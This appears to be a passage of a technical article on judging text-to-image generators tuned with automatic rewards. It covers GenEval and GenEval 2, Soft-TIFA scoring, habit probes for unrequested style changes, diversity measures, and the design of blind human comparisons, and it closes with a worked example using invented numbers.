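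In the second test, the training prompts specified two to four objects and the test prompts specified five or six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, a large gain outside the trained range, but more than half the pictures still had the wrong number of objects. A developer who needs pictures of six objects should include prompts for six objects in the training set.

The third test took the generator from the main run to T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects, relations and scoring rules.

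| Skill | Original generator | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Position in two dimensions | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Relations other than position | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The biggest gain, 0.260, is in position, the skill that GenEval's box comparisons reward most directly. The gain in depth is more surprising, because those comparisons can't measure it. Texture, which the training score ignored, fell slightly, by 0.010. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* scored the same untuned generator on the same benchmark, and its results differ from those of Liu and colleagues by up to 0.019, which gives a rough measure of how much such scores vary. The drop in texture is therefore weak evidence of harm, but variation of this size can't explain the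 gain in position.

### When the training score is a public benchmark

Flow-GRPO's main result, 0.95 on GenEval, is harder to interpret because training used the benchmark's own templates, detector and rules. The score is therefore the training reward measured on new prompts.

Kamath and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing GenEval with human judgement. Their 23,226 annotations cover images from eight generators, including some made from prompts that a language model had expanded with extra detail. The table shows the percentage of images accepted by GenEval and by the annotators for five of the generators.

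| Generator | GenEval, original prompts | People, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The detector gets the generators' ranking wrong as well as their scores. People rank Gemini first on both sets of prompts, but its GenEval rank is third on the first set and fourth on the second. No generator here scores above 87.2 on GenEval, even when people accept nearly all of its pictures. A generator that reaches 95 has therefore probably learned to draw pictures that are unusually easy for this detector to interpret. Those pictures may well be correct too, but the score can't be used to rank the generator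 against others that never trained on the detector.

The table also shows that rewriting the prompts raised FLUX.1-dev's human score from 73.1 to 95.3 without changing the model's weights. A developer should therefore give the original and tuned generators the same prompts, and also check whether the original with rewritten prompts does as well as the tuned one. Tuning papers could easily include this second comparison.

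Because the best generators had nearly reached the top of GenEval, Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Half of its 40 objects are outside COCO, and it adds materials, patterns, depth, actions such as chasing, and counts up to seven. Each prompt contains three to ten *atoms*, meaning individual objects, attributes, counts and relations. The bicycle prompt has seven. An image is correct only if every atom is, so a generator that gets each atom right 90% of the time, independently, will render 73% of three-atom prompts correctly but 35% of ten-atom ones. Human annotators judged that the best of the eight generators correctly rendered 35.8% of the prompts they checked.

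The benchmark's automatic score, Soft-TIFA, puts a separate question about each atom to a frozen VLM. TIFA, the earlier score by Hu and colleagues, counts right and wrong answers. Soft-TIFA uses the probability $p_k$ that the VLM assigns to the expected answer for atom k, and combines the K probabilities in two ways:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k, \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big)^{1/K}$$

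The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the fraction of atoms that are right, and the geometric mean (GM) falls sharply when any one of them is wrong. Suppose a picture shows two cows instead of three, and the VLM gives "three" a probability of 0.05 and the other six atoms 0.98 each. AM is then 0.85 and GM is 0.64. If the VLM is more confident that "three" is wrong and gives it 0.001, AM is 0.84 but GM drops to 0.37. GM therefore depends on how confident the VLM tends to be and is not a pass rate.

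Kamath and colleagues measured how often each score ranks a correct image above an incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, Soft-TIFA ranked the correct image higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. These differences are small. Soft-TIFA is preferable mainly because its agreement with human judgments has held up better on newer generators.

Open generators still have plenty of room to improve. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports a GM of 31.8 out of 100 and an AM of 78.3 for Qwen-Image-2512. The model gets 98.8% of objects right, but only 66.7% of counts, 61.4% of positions and 33.9% of actions, though the action score comes from only 86 questions.

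GenEval 2 will lose its value as a test if developers train on it in the same way. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* compared training on the 800 benchmark prompts with training on 800 new ones built from the same grammar. DiffusionNFT, using the share of questions each picture satisfied as its reward, reached a GM of 32.7 with the benchmark prompts and 27.4 with the new ones. The untuned generator scored 31.8, so training on the benchmark prompts gave a small gain and training on the new ones gave a loss. The score with the benchmark prompts varied by 4.5 points between runs, so the gap may be partly chance, and DiffusionNFT learned from only one picture per prompt. The paper's own method, HinT, scored about 49 with either set.

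### A different scorer for the same property

HinT trains a generator on a VLM's written corrections instead of a score, but judging the result raises the same problem. The VLM that writes the corrections, Qwen3-VL-32B, belongs to the same family as GenEval 2's official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, so the two may share errors. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* therefore put the same questions to InternVL3.5-38B, a model from another developer, and combined the answers in the same way. This table gives GM on benchmark prompts outside the training set.

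| Generator | Official judge: before | After | Second judge: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 | 44.7 | 50.4 | 59.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 47.9 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 | 25.4 | 40.9 | 43.9 |

The second judge scores the untuned generators' images about 16 points higher than the first does, so only the changes in score can be compared between judges. These changes are similar for the first two generators, which makes it unlikely that HinT merely exploited a weakness of the Qwen models. The gains on FLUX.2-klein are too small to be sure of, because results varied by about two points between training runs.

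*DreamSync* (2023) tuned a generator with feedback from the question-answering model BLIP-2. One of its two benchmarks also used BLIP-2 as the judge, so the paper used PaLI and human raters for the other.

Using the same questions makes the two judges easy to compare, but it also means that neither can notice anything the questions leave out.

### Changes nobody asked for

To find such changes, the developer needs to compare both versions of the generator on prompts unrelated to the training task, using the same starting noise for both. For a generator tuned on signs, these might be prompts for portraits, landscapes and paintings. For Flow-GRPO, the DrawBench ratings showed that image quality fell when the generator was trained without the KL penalty.

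Overall ratings can still miss a change of style. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* adds a *habit probe*, in which InternVL3.5-38B answers four yes-or-no questions about every test image. The questions cover warm sunset light, cold overcast light, a plain background without scenery, and the look of a faded film photograph. The probe reports the average probability of "yes".

To test this, the experimenters told the VLM that wrote the corrections to add sunset light to every scene. They then trained Qwen-Image-2512 with an older method that learns from whole rewritten prompts. GM improved from 31.8 to 37.6 even though the share of sunset images rose from 1.4% to 98.6%, because Soft-TIFA has no question about lighting and couldn't detect the change. With HinT, GM reached 49.3 and the sunset share was 1.2%.

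However, the probe also shows that HinT produces more plain backgrounds under ordinary training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their share rose from 62.2% to 76.2% after six rounds and 82.9% after nine. The paper presents this as preserving clean backgrounds, but users didn't ask for plainer pictures, just as they didn't ask for sunsets.

When Qwen3-VL-8B answered the sunset and background questions for 12,000 of the images, its answers correlated with InternVL's at 0.98 and 0.92. The probe is therefore reliable enough for such obvious features. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the questions. A sensible way is to look through 50 pairs of images from before and after training, write down every difference that recurs, and measure those differences on a larger set.

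Variety needs a separate check, with perhaps eight pictures per prompt from each generator. If f(x) is an image network's numerical description of picture x, the average distance between n pictures for the same prompt is

$$V(c) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1 - \cos\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

Mistakes can inflate a generator's diversity score. A generator that draws two, three or five giraffes when the prompt specifies four produces more varied pictures than one that always draws four. A fair comparison therefore measures diversity only among each generator's correct pictures.

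### Asking people

Liu and colleagues used only automatic measures for their checks, which is common. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found that 17 had no human evaluation. None of the other 20 reported how well their raters agreed.

A sound comparison needs enough prompts. In experiments by Otani and colleagues, rankings of competing generators became stable only with more than 500 samples. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If two generators are equally good, one generator's share of wins will fall within 9.8 percentage points of 50% in 95% of tests with 100 pairs, and within 4.4 points in 95% of tests with 500 pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55%, a developer needs about 780 pairs.

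More raters can't replace more prompts. If m people judge each pair and their votes have a correlation of ρ, then N votes are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 prompts, 30 raters and a correlation of 0.3, 600 votes are worth about 62.

Each rater should see one picture from the original generator and one from the tuned generator, for the same prompt and at the same size, without knowing which is which. The program should choose the sides at random, and the developer should not pick the pictures. Pairs suit this test because the original generator is the natural baseline for judging tuning. Otani and colleagues acknowledge that pairs are easier to judge and tend to give more consistent answers, but they prefer ratings of single images, since a generator may win only because the other was weak, and rankings from different studies are hard to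 compare. These are good reasons to rate single images when comparing many generators over several years.

Raters should judge separately which picture matches the prompt better and which looks better. A single overall preference would hide cases where the generator got better at drawing the right number of objects but lost detail.

Human ratings depend heavily on how the questions are worded and how the raters are screened. When Otani and colleagues used ordinary five-point labels, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.07 for match to the prompt and 0.18 for image quality. More specific questions and labels raised it to 0.26 and 0.39. Careless raters also hide real differences. Raters screened only for age and past approval gave generated images an average quality of 3.81 out of 5 and real photographs 4.78. Raters with the platform's top status gave 2.65 and 4.58, a gap about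 twice as large.

Agreement also depends on the prompts. It was above 0.4 on ordinary photo captions but below 0.2 on DrawBench, whose prompts include rare words and misspellings. If agreement is that low in a developer's own test, the prompts or the questions probably need work before anyone interprets the votes. The expense is manageable, since the main study collected 15,000 annotations in 30 hours at five cents per task, or at most $750 before fees.

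### Reading a set of results

Suppose a developer has tuned a generator using an object detector's counts as feedback and run all of these checks. The numbers in this example are invented. In the blind comparison, three people judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result.

| Check | Original | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: correct counts, training prompts | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Same detector, new prompts | 0.50 | 0.90 |
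| Same detector, objects not in training | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| VLM not used in training, new prompts | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| People counting, 200 new images per generator | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| VLM's quality rating (1 to 5), unrelated prompts | 3.40 | 3.36 |
| Variety among correct pictures | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Plain backgrounds, new prompts | 22% | 47% |
| Blind pairs, 600 prompts: better match | 39% | 61% |
| Blind pairs, 600 prompts: better-looking | 56% | 44% |

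The top row shows only that the optimisation worked. The second row rules out memorised prompts as the explanation, and the third shows that most of the gain carries over to other objects. All three results come from the detector that supplied the rewards.

The generator's counting score rose by 40 points when measured by the detector, but by only 19 when measured by the VLM and 20 when measured by people. With 200 images from each generator, the 95% interval for the human-measured gain is about 11 to 29 points, so counting has improved, but only about half as much as the detector's scores indicate. The detector's score was slightly below the human score before training, at 0.50 against 0.56, and is now above it, at 0.90 against 0.76, because the generator has learned to produce objects that the detector counts but people don't.

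The quality rating has barely changed, but this isn't reassuring because such ratings respond weakly to losses that people notice. Variety has fallen by almost a quarter. Fewer mistakes can't explain this fall, because the comparison left out the incorrect pictures. Plain backgrounds have more than doubled, as one would expect from training against a detector, and this probably explains part of the fall in variety.

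In the blind comparison, people find that the tuned generator follows the prompt better, by 61% to 39%, but that its pictures look worse, by 56% to 44%. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

This generator is an improvement for someone who makes counting worksheets for children, and the plain backgrounds may even help. It shouldn't replace the original for general use. The developer should return to an earlier saved version or train again with a KL penalty, then repeat the checks on prompts that weren't used to make this decision.
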